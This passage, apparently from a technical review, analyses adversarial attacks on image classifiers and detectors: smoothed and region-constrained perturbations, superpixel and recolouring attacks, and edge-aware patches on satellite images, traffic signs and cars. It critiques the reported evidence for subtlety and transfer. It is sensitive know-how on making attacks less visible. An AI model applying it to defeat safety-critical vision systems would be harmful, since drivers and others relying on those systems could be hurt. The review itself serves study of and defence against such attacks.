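Building smoothing into the Carlini and Wagner attack reduced the 2-norm of its perturbations by 39% on photographs, with almost no loss of success. The table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that smoothness "comes for free" when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. As with the capped 1-norm attacks, an extra restriction can't help a perfect search find smaller perturbations, so the original attack must have missed some. Plain projected gradient descent did find smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues note this gap and suggest that the optimiser in the Carlini and Wagner attack handles the 2-norm penalty badly.

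With the shortcut, the smoothed gradient has little in common with the original on some pictures, so a step along it barely lowers the loss and the attack has to make larger changes. Smoothing also increases the time per photograph from 47 seconds to 205.

The study measured visibility with a score called most apparent distortion, which had come closest to viewers' judgements in an earlier comparison of 15 measures. The smoothed attack scored better than the unsmoothed Carlini and Wagner attack on 93% of the photographs, but the unsmoothed attack's changes were much larger on average. So the result doesn't show whether a smooth perturbation with a 2-norm of 3.00 is harder to see than a plain one of 1.80. The study also didn't test the images on viewers of its own.

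The smoothed attack transferred less well to altered models. When a filter cleaned the picture before InceptionV3 received it, perturbations computed without the filter succeeded 68% of the time with smoothing and 82% without. Part of the difference is due to size, since the smoothed perturbations had an average 2-norm of 2.91 and the unsmoothed ones 4.75. Counting only perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 5, the smoothed attack did better, at 67% to 50%. Neither attack fooled an adversarially trained version of the model more than 2% of the time. Even when the attacker had full access to that version, smoothing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

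### One change for all pixels of similar brightness

*Structure Matters* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter rule. It divides a picture into areas and the range of pixel values into intervals. All values in the same area and interval form a "structure pattern", and the attack must change them all by the same amount. The search uses projected gradient descent to adjust one number per pattern.

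In the experiments, the "areas" were the three colour channels, each divided into 255 intervals about one brightness level wide. Every pixel with a red value of 120 therefore gets the same change in red, whether it is part of a lawn or a jacket. This resembles adjusting the colour curves in a photo editor more than shading one region at a time. Values of 120 and 121 can also change in opposite directions, so a sky that varies by one level could become rough.

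The rule leaves an attacker at most 765 numbers to choose, compared with 3,072 in an unrestricted attack on a CIFAR-10 picture. In exchange, Peng and colleagues allow changes of up to 20 brightness levels, while their comparison attack, which used projected gradient descent, was limited to 8. They argue that the size of the changes affects success more than the number of values chosen separately. In their tests, raising the limit on size kept improving the attack, while adding intervals made little difference after a certain point.

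They report that the attack transfers well, meaning that pictures computed on one model also mislead others. Their transfer score on CIFAR-10 was 28.5% higher than that of projected gradient descent and 387% higher than that of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The score is the inverse of the average gap between a model's accuracy and the accuracy of the model used to compute the pictures. An attack that failed equally on every model would also score well, so interpreting the score requires the accuracies too. The attack's larger limit could also explain the advantage, apart from any effect of structure.

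In the preprint, Peng and colleagues say that transfer declines as the number of intervals grows, but in the conference version they say that it levels off. In both versions, they call the pictures natural on the basis of a few examples. An even change plausibly looks cleaner than speckle on handwritten digits, which have large areas of plain black, but nobody tested this with viewers.

### Superpixels

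A superpixel is a small group of adjacent pixels with similar colours. The usual way to find them is an algorithm called SLIC, which places centres at regular intervals and assigns each pixel to the centre with the lowest total of:

colour distance + α · distance in the picture

This α is separate from the smoothing setting. Suppose a pixel is 3 pixels from centre A with a colour distance of 20, and 5 pixels from centre B with a colour distance of 4. At α = 10, the totals for A and B are 50 and 54, so the pixel joins A, the nearer centre. At α = 1, they are 23 and 9, so it joins B, whose colour is closer. Lowering α therefore changes the groups from compact blocks to ragged shapes that follow colour.

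Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, apply a single change across each superpixel and alter only the salient parts of the picture, such as the main object. They report that the attack keeps its strength under these restrictions, survives image processing better than earlier attacks, and is harder to detect with programs that look for hidden signals. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) prefers superpixels to total variation because they produce even areas with hard boundaries, whereas total variation only smooths the colours into one another.

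Superpixels can also make a black-box attack more efficient. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) begins by raising every pixel value by 4 brightness levels. It then picks a superpixel in one colour channel, switches its change from +4 to −4 or back, and queries the model. It keeps the switch if the attack improves. After trying every superpixel, it divides the picture more finely, into up to 4, 16, 64 and then 256 superpixels.

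Earlier attacks of this type reverse squares or rectangles. With 1,000 queries per picture, superpixels raised the success rate on 19 ImageNet models by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack for each model. On an ordinary ResNet-50, superpixels reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for the best attack with squares. After 100 queries, however, an attack with rectangles had a higher success rate on that model than superpixels, 50.1% compared with 47.5%. These rates count every picture the model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without an attack.

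All the attacks had the same limit of 4/255, so the superpixels improved the search and were not meant to hide the perturbation. Two adjacent superpixels in a clear sky can get changes of +4 and −4, which creates a step of 8 levels along a line that isn't in the scene.

### Semantic regions

Semantic segmentation divides a picture into meaningful parts, such as people, sky and water, so an attack can suit its changes to the object as well as its outline. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses it to recolour parts of a photograph without altering their lightness. The attack leaves people unchanged and keeps vegetation, sky and water within natural colour ranges. Everything else, such as walls and curtains, may take any colour. The attack tries random colour shifts, starting with small ones, until the classifier errs, and it needs no gradient.

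They compared ColorFool with other attacks, including a version of ColorFool without the rules for particular kinds of region. The table gives success rates on ImageNet for pictures computed on ResNet-50, along with the Neural Image Assessment score for predicted picture quality:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | – | – | – | 5.23 |
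| Basic Iterative Method, infinity-norm limit | 87% | 12% | 9% | 4.88 |
| SparseFool, minimises the 1-norm | 99% | 17% | 18% | 4.97 |
| SemanticAdv, shifts all colours | 89% | 54% | 77% | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 95% | 36% | 61% | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 92% | 35% | 59% | 5.24 |

The two versions of ColorFool transfer almost equally well, so the region rules reduce transfer only slightly. ColorFool's advantage over the norm-limited attacks probably comes from the size and smoothness of its colour changes. Transfer also depends on the model used to compute the pictures. ColorFool pictures computed on AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, misled ResNet-50 only 11% of the time.

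The quality score is a poor measure of naturalness. Shamsabadi and colleagues write that the version without region rules produces unrealistic colours, yet it gets the same score as the full version, and both score slightly above the original photographs. The score therefore can't show that the region rules removed the unrealistic colours.

Human ratings of related attacks are less favourable. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes its recoloured pictures as very natural, but they had the lowest average rating in Fazlija and colleagues' study. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced the recolouring attack cAdv. Larger colour changes transferred and resisted defences better, but people in the paper's user study found them slightly less realistic. The attack also produced blobs of colour with no matching change in brightness. In natural pictures most colour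 changes occur along edges, so a colour boundary within an evenly lit surface is unusual for a classifier and could look odd to a person too.

### What one change per region costs

Forcing a whole region to change together weakens an attack because the gradient usually has different signs at different pixels. Under an infinity-norm limit of ε, separate changes lower the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ| in the straight-line approximation. If every value in a region must change by the same amount, the best it can do is ε · |Σgᵢ|, because the positive and negative gradients partly cancel. The fraction of the gain it keeps is:

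fraction kept = |Σgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

For gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −1, the sum is 1 and the sum of the absolute values is 7, so the attack keeps one seventh. With several regions, the numerator becomes the sum of |Σgᵢ| over the regions.

If 100 gradients have equal size and random signs, their sum is rarely zero. On average, one sign outnumbers the other by about √(2 × 100/π), or 8. The attack therefore keeps about 8% of the gain and would need changes about 12 times as large to recover the rest. A change of 8 brightness levels would become one of about 100, which is far too large to be subtle.

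For a region of m values, the fraction kept is about √(2/(πm)), so a region four times as large keeps half as much:

| Values in the region | Share of gain kept with random signs | Required increase in the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 2.7 times |
| 25 | 16% | 6 times |
| 100 | 8% | 12.6 times |
| 400 | 4% | 25 times |

Under a 2-norm limit, the attack loses a little less of its effect. If a picture contains many regions of 100 values, the attack can make larger changes in the regions where the signs happen to agree, and it keeps about 10% of its effect.

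Correlated gradients cancel much less. If 60 of the 100 gradients have one sign and 40 the other, the surplus is 20 and the change has to be 5 times as large. With a split of 75 to 25 it has to be twice as large, and with 90 to 10 only 1.25 times. As the region grows, the surplus remains the same fraction of the total if the split stays the same.

In the four-pixel row, suppose the raw changes (+4, −2, +1, +3) are proportional to the negative gradient of the loss. In suitable units, the left pair lowers the loss by 20 before smoothing but only by 2 afterwards, because its two raw changes have opposite signs. The right pair's changes have the same sign, and its reduction in loss falls only from 10 to 8. The smoothed changes are also smaller, and when scaled up to the original 2-norm, they achieve 58% of the original total reduction in loss.

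The published attacks roughly fit this arithmetic. With 3,072 values and at most 765 patterns, the groups in Peng and colleagues' attack contain about four values each on average. Random signs would require changes 2.7 times as large, and their limit of 20 levels is 2.5 times the usual 8. The match is partly coincidence, since they chose the limit and real pictures have groups of very different sizes. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same 765 patterns would contain almost 200 values each, so the rule would be much more restrictive.

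Superpixels appear to keep more of the gain than they would if the gradient signs inside them were random. With 1,000 queries, Oe and colleagues' attack gets as far as dividing the image into 256 pieces, which average 196 pixels in a photograph of that size. If the signs were random, a region of 196 pixels would keep 5.7% of the gain, so changing the whole region by 4 levels would do no more than changing each pixel separately by about a quarter of a level. The attack's high success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 suggests that gradients within a superpixel agree more often than chance, although that model may be vulnerable to very small changes.

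The paper also compared superpixels of many shapes in attacks on an adversarially trained model. The attack worked best when the superpixels were compact and varied little in colour, as expected if gradients agree more among nearby pixels of similar colour. This evidence is indirect because the test measured the attack's success, not the gradients.

Picture-guided smoothing avoids some of this disadvantage because it barely constrains textured areas, but it works less well on pictures with few of them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one of the photographs that needed the largest changes was flat along stripes, so the attack could choose few values independently.

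### When the segmentation is wrong

A rule that ties the perturbation to regions is only as good as the regions. The table divides the same four-pixel row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) in four ways and gives each region the average of its raw changes. The last column compares the gains after scaling all the perturbations to the same 2-norm:

| Division of the row | Changes | Largest jump inside a real region | Jump at the real edge | Share of gain kept |
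|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two and two | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 58% |
| Boundary one pixel too far left | 4, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 76% |
| No boundary found | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| A boundary at every pixel | 4, −2, 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% |

With the boundary in the wrong place, the perturbation jumps in the middle of the dark area, where nothing in the picture hides the jump, rather than at the edge, where it would be harder to see. Yet the attack is stronger than with the correct division, because the misplaced boundary happens to separate two pixels whose gradients have opposite signs. A designer who checks only the success rate could therefore mistake a bad segmentation for a good one. Measuring the perturbation's jumps away from edges in the picture is one safeguard.

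A missed boundary is usually less conspicuous than a false one. If a segmentation merges a grey roof with a grey road, both get the same change, which weakens the attack somewhat but creates no false line. A missed boundary matters more when the two regions need different treatment. If ColorFool's segmentation labelled a person's arm as part of a wall, the arm would lose its protection and could turn green.

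Extra boundaries are a particular problem with superpixels because SLIC divides even a cloudless sky into cells. If the attack changes neighbouring cells differently, their outlines may show. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people noticed a changed square on the panda picture sooner than a change to the whole picture. Merging cells of nearly the same colour before the attack would remove many of the extra boundaries, but the attack would lose more of its gain because opposite signs cancel within the larger regions.

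## Edge terms for opaque patches in satellite and street images

An opaque patch hides the edges beneath it. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a building leaves the roof's outline visible, but a patch over part of the roof hides the outline there unless the patch reproduces it. Czaja and colleagues added a term to their attack on satellite images to encourage this. Three patch attacks from 2025 and 2026 use edges in other ways or ignore them.

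### One patch for repeated views of a place

A satellite usually passes over the same place every few days, so a classifier may receive many pictures of it, taken in different seasons and weather. Czaja and colleagues looked for a single patch that would produce the same wrong label in all of them. If x₁ to xₘ are the pictures and r is the patch, the search minimises:

Σ J(xᵢ ⊕ r) + 0.001 · Σ d₁(xᵢ, r) + 0.1 · Σ d₂(xᵢ, r)

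The symbol ⊕ means the patch replaces the pixels it covers. J is the attack loss, d₁ is the 2-norm distance between the patch and the scene underneath, and d₂ is a distance between the patch and strong edges in the scene. Each sum runs over all the pictures used in the design. Before each overlay, the program scales the patch using the picture's recorded metres per pixel, so it covers the same area of ground in every picture. One patch can't closely match a field that is green in one picture and brown in the next, so changes between views also limit how subtle it can be.

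The pictures came from Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images with 63 labels for types of building and land use. The classifier, a version of the DenseNet network, labels each picture separately. Czaja and colleagues wanted at least eight good views of each place. They kept only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, with the camera within 30 degrees of vertical, little cloud, and the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon. This left 66 sequences.

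They chose four target labels before running any tests: "crop field", "hospital", "office building" and "park". The patch was a flat square in the centre of the picture, made of half-metre elements with one colour each. They designed it on either the first picture in a sequence or the first four:

| Patch width | Pictures used in the design | Target label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
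| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Designing the patch on four pictures helped more than enlarging it, since the 30-metre patch designed on four pictures produced the target label more often than the 50-metre patch designed on one.

The attack often failed on large places such as stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks. Czaja and colleagues suggest that the patch covers too few pixels there, because the program shrinks every picture to the same size. A 50-metre patch fills a quarter of a picture that is 100 metres across, but less than 2% of one that is 400 metres across. They found that attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels, which supports this explanation.

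### Roofs, shadows and a term without a formula

The edge term is included because a flat patch doesn't account for the height and lighting of whatever it covers. It may extend past a roof onto the ground several metres below, or lie partly in a building's shadow. Brightness usually changes abruptly at the edge of a roof or shadow, so a patch with no change there looks pasted on.

A three-dimensional model would show where the boundaries are, but Czaja and colleagues didn't have one. They proposed segmentation instead, which would let the attack treat roof and ground differently. The Canny edges in their experiments did not allow this.

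They describe the edge term only in words, as encouraging a small 2-norm distance between the attack and strong edge-like structure in the scene. That description fits at least three formulas:

- **Edge map:** compare the patch's values with the 0s and 1s of the edge map.
- **Edge pixels:** compare the patch with the scene, but only at pixels that the edge map marks.
- **Steps:** compare the differences between neighbouring pixels in the patch with those in the scene.

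Take a row of four scene pixels, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, with the edge map 0, 1, 1, 0. The table gives the sum of squared differences for four invented patches:

| Patch | Values | Edge map | Edge pixels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| The scene, slightly lighter | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A bright line along the edge | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 2.36 |
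| Correct at the edge, arbitrary elsewhere | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.98 |

Each formula gives its lowest penalty to a different patch. For the first, that patch has a bright line that isn't in the scene, while the second allows any colours away from the edge. Only the third gives its lowest penalty to the patch that keeps the boundary and adds no others. Czaja and colleagues wanted this for roofs and shadows, although their wording is closer to the first two formulas.

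The weights don't show how much each term mattered either, because a term's effect also depends on the size of the distance its weight multiplies. The edge term's weight is a hundred times that of the 2-norm term. Suppose a patch covers a quarter of a 229-by-229-pixel colour picture and differs from the scene by 0.2 at every value. The 2-norm is then about 40, which adds only 0.04 to the total, less than the attack loss falls when the target label's probability rises from 90% to 95%. If the program squares the 2-norm, as many do, the same patch adds about 1.6, which is a substantial penalty.

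All six experiments include the edge term, so they can't show whether it made the patches harder to see or the attack weaker. There was no test with viewers. Czaja and colleagues show one patch that makes the classifier label a place of worship as a hospital. They describe it as "reasonably subtle" but add that it only partly matches the building's outline.

The pictures in a sequence also do not line up exactly. A line that follows the roof's edge in the first picture may lie beside the edge in the second, where it would be an extra line instead of a continuation of the roof. Segmentation would have the same problem unless the program aligned the pictures first.

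### Success on new views

Czaja and colleagues do not state whether their success rates include the pictures used to design the patch. This matters because, in a sequence of eight, a patch that worked only on its design pictures would succeed on 12.5% of the pictures if designed on one and on 50% if designed on four. These numbers fall within the reported ranges of 11.9% to 19.2% and 31.3% to 53.1%, respectively.

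The 50-metre patch designed on four pictures had a success rate of 53.1%. If the rate excludes the design pictures, the patch produced the target label in more than half of the new views. If the rate includes them, and the patch worked on all four design pictures in a sequence of eight, the patch produced the target label in about 6% of the other four.

However, the patches did not always work on the design pictures. In one example, a patch changed the label on the first picture of a sequence from "helipad" to "office building", which was not the target label. The first picture is a design picture in all six experiments. The second picture looks much the same, but the classifier still labeled it "helipad".

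The rates for any wrong label are more informative. The 30-metre patch designed on one picture caused errors in 38.1% of pictures. The design picture makes up at most an eighth of a sequence, so even if the patch always worked on it, the classifier must have mislabelled at least 29% of the other pictures. Some of these errors may have occurred only because the patch covered the middle of the scene. The experiments didn't include a patch of random colours, which would have shown how many.

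### Edges in later patch attacks

Czaja and colleagues used one penalty for several tasks that later work handles separately. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) places a patch along the outline of a traffic sign. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) looks for a part of a photograph where a square patch is both effective and hard to see. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) puts patches on or around cars seen from above.

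| Patch | Role of edges | Other terms or rules for appearance | Evidence about visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes, 2018 | Penalty on distance from Canny edges | 2-norm distance from the covered scene | Example pictures |
| Traffic signs, 2025 | Patch follows the sign's outline | Colour, texture and total variation | Similarity scores |
| IAP, 2025 | Smaller changes at horizontal and vertical edges | Fixed colour ratios and a weighted distance | Similarity scores and 28 viewers |
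| Cars from above, 2026 | None | Total variation and printable colours | Example patches |

For the traffic signs, "edge" means the rim of the sign. A segmentation program finds the sign, and the attack may alter only a ring along its outline, whose width is 4% of the picture's shorter side. Ji and colleagues chose the rim because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle and would notice a patch there. This argument relies on attention rather than visual masking.

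Ji and colleagues' colour term compares the average CIELAB colour of the patch with that of the background ring. It applies no penalty until the distance between the two exceeds 12, although they describe distances of 10 or more as clearly noticeable. Averaging also hides differences within the patch. A patch that is half black and half white has an average lightness of 50, so its distance from a mid-grey background of the same lightness is zero.

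Two of the texture terms compare the patch with the background, one by how strongly the features of an image network occur together and the other by how much fine and coarse detail there is. A third term penalises the patch's total variation.

A switch keeps these terms close to zero until the colours are similar. If ΔE is the colour distance, the switch multiplies them by:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(4 · (ΔE − 12)))

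This is about 0.02 at a distance of 13, 0.5 at 12 and 0.98 at 11. The search therefore matches the average colour first and the texture afterwards. The first texture term does not depend on where features occur, so a patch can match the texture of the background without continuing any particular line in the background.

IAP instead starts with a patch that is an exact copy of the pixels it replaces, so every roof edge and shadow is already present. The attack then changes the copy step by step, much as an added perturbation changes a photograph. IAP works on one picture at a time, which avoids the seasonal changes and misalignment in the satellite sequences.

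Dutta and Zhang choose the patch's location by multiplying two maps. One is a Grad-CAM map of how much each pixel matters to the classifier, and the other is Croce and Hein's σ, which is near zero in flat areas and on clean horizontal or vertical edges. They place the patch on the square where the products have the highest sum. For example, a pixel with an importance of 0.9 on a plain wall where σ is 0.1 adds 0.09, while a pixel with an importance of 0.4 in foliage where σ is 0.5 adds 0.20.

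The same σ also controls each step of the search. Apart from a small constant, the step multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor:

factor = 1 − (step size) · (average gradient of the three colours) · σ

If the step size times the average gradient is −0.2, a pixel of (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) in foliage with a σ of 0.5 becomes (0.66, 0.44, 0.22). On a wall with a σ of 0.05, it becomes (0.606, 0.404, 0.202). The pixel gets lighter or darker, but the ratios between its colour values stay the same unless a value reaches the limit of 1.

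The loss for the car patches has no term that compares the patch with the scene. Woo and Lee minimise the detector's highest objectness score, which measures its confidence that an object is present, plus penalties for total variation and for colours that printers can't reproduce. The resulting patch may be smooth and printable but look nothing like the car or the road.

### What the ablations show

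An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its effect. Czaja and colleagues report no ablation of their edge term, and the later results show why such a test matters.

IAP includes a penalty for visible change, in addition to the σ in its steps. When Dutta and Zhang varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 13, it made almost no difference. The patch's SSIM, measured inside the square, stayed between 0.943 and 0.946, and the success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.1%. It is unclear whether Czaja and colleagues' edge term was essential or just as redundant.

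Changing the search steps had a much larger effect. When Dutta and Zhang replaced them with those of Adam, a standard optimiser, success rose from 99.4% to 100%, but SSIM inside the square fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The original steps already shrink changes in smooth areas, which explains why a penalty on the same changes adds so little. The swap removes both the σ weights and the rule on colour ratios, so it doesn't show which matters more.

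Ji and colleagues varied only the width of the ring and tested none of the colour or texture terms separately. A wider ring gave a higher success rate but covered more of the sign. For IAP, enlarging the square patch from 2% to 14% of the picture raised the success rate from 72.2% to 99.4% and improved SSIM inside the square from 0.64 to 0.97. A larger square lets the attack change each pixel less, whereas a patch that simply covers the scene becomes more conspicuous as it grows.

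Woo and Lee varied the weight on total variation for strips placed around a car. The score is the average percentage by which the strips lowered the detector's objectness score:

| Weight on total variation | Reduction in objectness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2.5 | 79% |
| 5.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 47% |

Some smoothness made the attack much stronger, as Eykholt and colleagues also found with stop signs. At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, but they still lowered the score more than strips of random colours did (21%). Woo and Lee chose a weight of 2.5 partly because the patches looked less unnatural to them, but they did not test this with other viewers.

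### Similarity scores and a test with viewers

Ji and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.929 for their rings on signs, compared with 0.783 for projected gradient descent and 0.818 for an attack that imitates shadows. The brightly coloured patch of Brown and colleagues, which was not designed to be inconspicuous, scored highest at 0.959. It covered only 3.5% of the picture, so most of the windows that SSIM averages were unchanged.

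Scoring only the patch area avoids this problem. In Dutta and Zhang's tests, a square IAP patch covering 2% of the picture had an SSIM of 0.992 over the whole picture but only 0.64 inside the square. For a patch covering 14%, the scores were 0.994 and 0.97. The whole-picture scores are almost equal, although the smaller patch is much less like what it covers.

Ji and colleagues also report an average change of 6.3 over the whole picture, apparently in brightness levels, which suggests that their rings are not faint. The ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average and the rest stay the same, so the pixels inside it must change by more than 60 levels on average. People may still overlook a coloured rim on a sign, but the similarity scores can't establish whether they do. Ji and colleagues leave a study with viewers to future work.

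Dutta and Zhang did run such a study. They showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of pictures, each an original and an altered version. Half the altered pictures came from IAP and half from projected gradient descent confined to a patch, with a limit of 16/255. Participants could choose the left picture, the right picture, "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the others.

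This is much better evidence of subtlety than a few examples, especially because the participants could compare the two pictures directly. But the 4.2% may understate how well people could tell the pictures apart, since someone with a faint suspicion about the left picture could still choose "both look clean". A forced choice between left and right could have revealed such suspicions. The comparison patch was also easy to improve on, since nearly everyone saw it.

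The study doesn't isolate the effect of edges, because IAP starts from the same pixels as the other attack but differs in location, colour rule and weights. Dutta and Zhang also acknowledge that the method ignores a pixel's neighbours when changing it, so single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark.

The IAP patches were hard for software to find as well. Dutta and Zhang tested six defences that look for patches and try to remove their effect. The attack still produced its target label in 79% to 100% of pictures. Against one defence, which uses segmentation to locate the patch, IAP succeeded every time, while none of four other attacks succeeded more than 12% of the time.

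### Success in digital tests and after printing

Success rates for the four kinds of patch are not directly comparable. IAP was tested on single photographs with one target label, "toaster", and succeeded in 99.1% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the classifier. Czaja and colleagues also targeted chosen labels, but across changing views. Ji and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Over 100 rounds of training, their digital success rates on four sign classifiers were between 80% and 92% in the best rounds and between 31% and 52% in the weakest, so reporting the best round favours the attack.

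Woo and Lee included the control that the satellite study lacked. They compared optimised patches with patches of random colours in the same positions. Mean average precision measures how well the detector finds cars, and it was 56.2% without any patch:

| Position | Precision, random colours | Precision, optimised | Objectness reduction, random colours | Objectness reduction, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
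| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29% | 73% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 21% | 86% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | 16% | 67% |

Random colours on the roof account for about 70% of the fall in precision. The optimised pattern has a clear effect of its own, but anyone who measured only the optimised patch would overestimate that effect.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow, and concluded that this did not help, mainly because it usually reduced objectness less. However, the patches trained with weather were stronger in all six comparisons when measured by mean average precision.

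Ji and colleagues photographed printed pictures of altered signs from up to 1.5 metres away. The patches caused errors in 78.3% of cases on the classifier used to design them, and in 43% to 52% on three others. They caused fewer errors at greater distances. Ji and colleagues had picked the examples that transferred best in digital tests, so a typical patch would probably do worse.

The printed version of IAP caused a wrong label in 70% of tests on average, but it was made differently from the patch that viewers had failed to notice. Dutta and Zhang started it from a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels, and counted any wrong label as a success. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the nearly invisible patches still work when printed.

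For the cars, Woo and Lee report the average objectness score with a printed patch divided by the average without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For parked cars in sunlight on a side street, the ratios were 0.25 and 0.29 with the patch on the roof, and 0.43 and 0.75 with strips around the car. The digital ranking by objectness was reversed. The table's caption cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2022), so the measurements may come from that earlier study.

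According to Woo and Lee, the reversal occurs because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground depend on their exact position relative to it. Small placement errors or a change of viewpoint alter that position. A patch designed to continue a roof edge or a shadow's border would also depend on its exact position, and the shadow's border moves with the sun.

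## When the scene leaves no room for a subtle perturbation

In some scenes there is no subtle perturbation to find, however long the attacker searches.

### Three conditions at once

In a subtle attack, the perturbation must stay within the visibility limit, belong to the feasible set (the changes that the image format, material, light source or sensor can produce), and make the model err. If no perturbation meets all three conditions, a better search method won't find one.

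It isn't enough for the conditions to be compatible in pairs. Take an invented classifier that errs when 2r₁ + r₂ reaches 0.20, where r₁ and r₂ are the changes to two pixels. The visibility limit is 0.08 for each pixel, and the attacker's light source can't brighten the first pixel by more than 0.02:

| Changes (r₁, r₂) | Within the visibility limit | Feasible | 2r₁ + r₂ | Causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
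| 0.08, 0.04 | Yes | No | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.02, 0.16 | No | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.02, 0.08 | Yes | Yes | 0.12 | No |

A perturbation can meet any two of the conditions, but one that stays within both limits can't total more than 0.12. A successful digital attack and a device that can produce faint changes are therefore not enough for a subtle physical attack.

A subtle perturbation may be impossible because the scene, such as a clear sky or a bare wall, can't hide it, or because the scene or the attacker's equipment makes the change impossible to produce. For example, a projector can't brighten a pixel that is already at the camera's maximum, and a printer can't print a colour outside its range. A stronger projector may be able to change how a dark surface looks, but it won't help hide a pattern in the sky.

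A tester can look for what blocks the attack by removing one limit at a time. In the example, the attack succeeds if the tester removes either limit, so neither limit blocks it alone.

Czaja and colleagues point out that one satellite image can span 11.3 kilometres at a resolution finer than a metre, so an attacker could not plausibly alter the whole scene slightly. A physical attack has to change a few small areas instead. In images that record many wavelengths, the attacker may also be unable to choose a pixel's values freely, because those values depend on the mixture of materials on the ground.

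### A fixed patch over a changing scene

One opaque patch can't match a field in every season. Czaja and colleagues therefore say that whether a perturbation can stay visually subtle across repeated views is "somewhat signal dependent". They give no formula, but a short calculation shows why.

Suppose that one pixel has the values x₁ to xₘ in m views, with an average of x̄, and that the patch has the value r there in every view. The difference r − xᵢ is the sum of (r − x̄) and (x̄ − xᵢ). Squaring it and averaging over the views gives:

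(1/m) · Σ (r − xᵢ)² = (r − x̄)² + (1/m) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the scene over time, and it doesn't contain r. The mean squared difference between the patch and the views is therefore at least the scene's variance, and it reaches this minimum only if the patch has the scene's average value.

Here are two invented pixels with the same average. The differences are root-mean-square values on the 0–255 scale:

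| Brightness in four views | Average | Variance | Smallest possible difference | Difference if the attack needs r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.0425 | 53 levels | 65 levels |
| 0.44, 0.45, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 2 levels | 38 levels |

By this measure, the least visible patch is the same grey in both cases. It nearly disappears in the steady scene but differs from the changing scene by about 53 levels, even before the attacker alters it to mislead the classifier. For a whole patch, the minimum visibility is the average variance of all the values it covers. A tester can calculate this from the pictures without running an attack.

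If the patch in the changing scene also changed, with one version for the two dark views and another for the two bright ones, the floor would drop from 53 levels to 13.

Changes in lighting also matter less than the formula suggests, because the same light falls on a real patch. If the ground reflects half the light and the light doubles, the ground's brightness might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A patch that also reflects half the light would match the ground in both lights. A digital test that pastes the same colours into both pictures would give a floor of 38 levels, but this is an artefact of the test. The floor is real for changes that the patch doesn't share, such as crops growing around it.

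A patch that differs greatly from the scene isn't always suspicious. A grey rectangle in a green field may pass for the roof of a shed, so the minimum difference limits how well a patch can blend in, not how plausible it can look. This minimum also applies only to patches that replace the scene. A pattern added to each picture can be as faint as the attacker likes, even if the pictures have nothing in common.

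Variation between views weakens the attack as well as exposing it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested simulated decals on vehicles seen from above. The target was a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. For 24 frames, they compared a decal designed for that frame alone with a single decal designed for many vehicles, altitudes and placements. The table gives the share of the vehicle's pixels that the model no longer marked, counting only pixels outside the decal:

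| Decal | One decal for all frames | A separate decal for each frame |
|---|---|---|
| With limits on colour and detail | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| No such limits | 6.5% | 47.0% |

The scores for the separate decals are an upper bound, since Shrestha and colleagues scored each decal on the frame used to design it. Even so, requiring one decal to work everywhere reduced its effect beyond its own outline more than limiting its colour and detail did.

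### What a projector can reach

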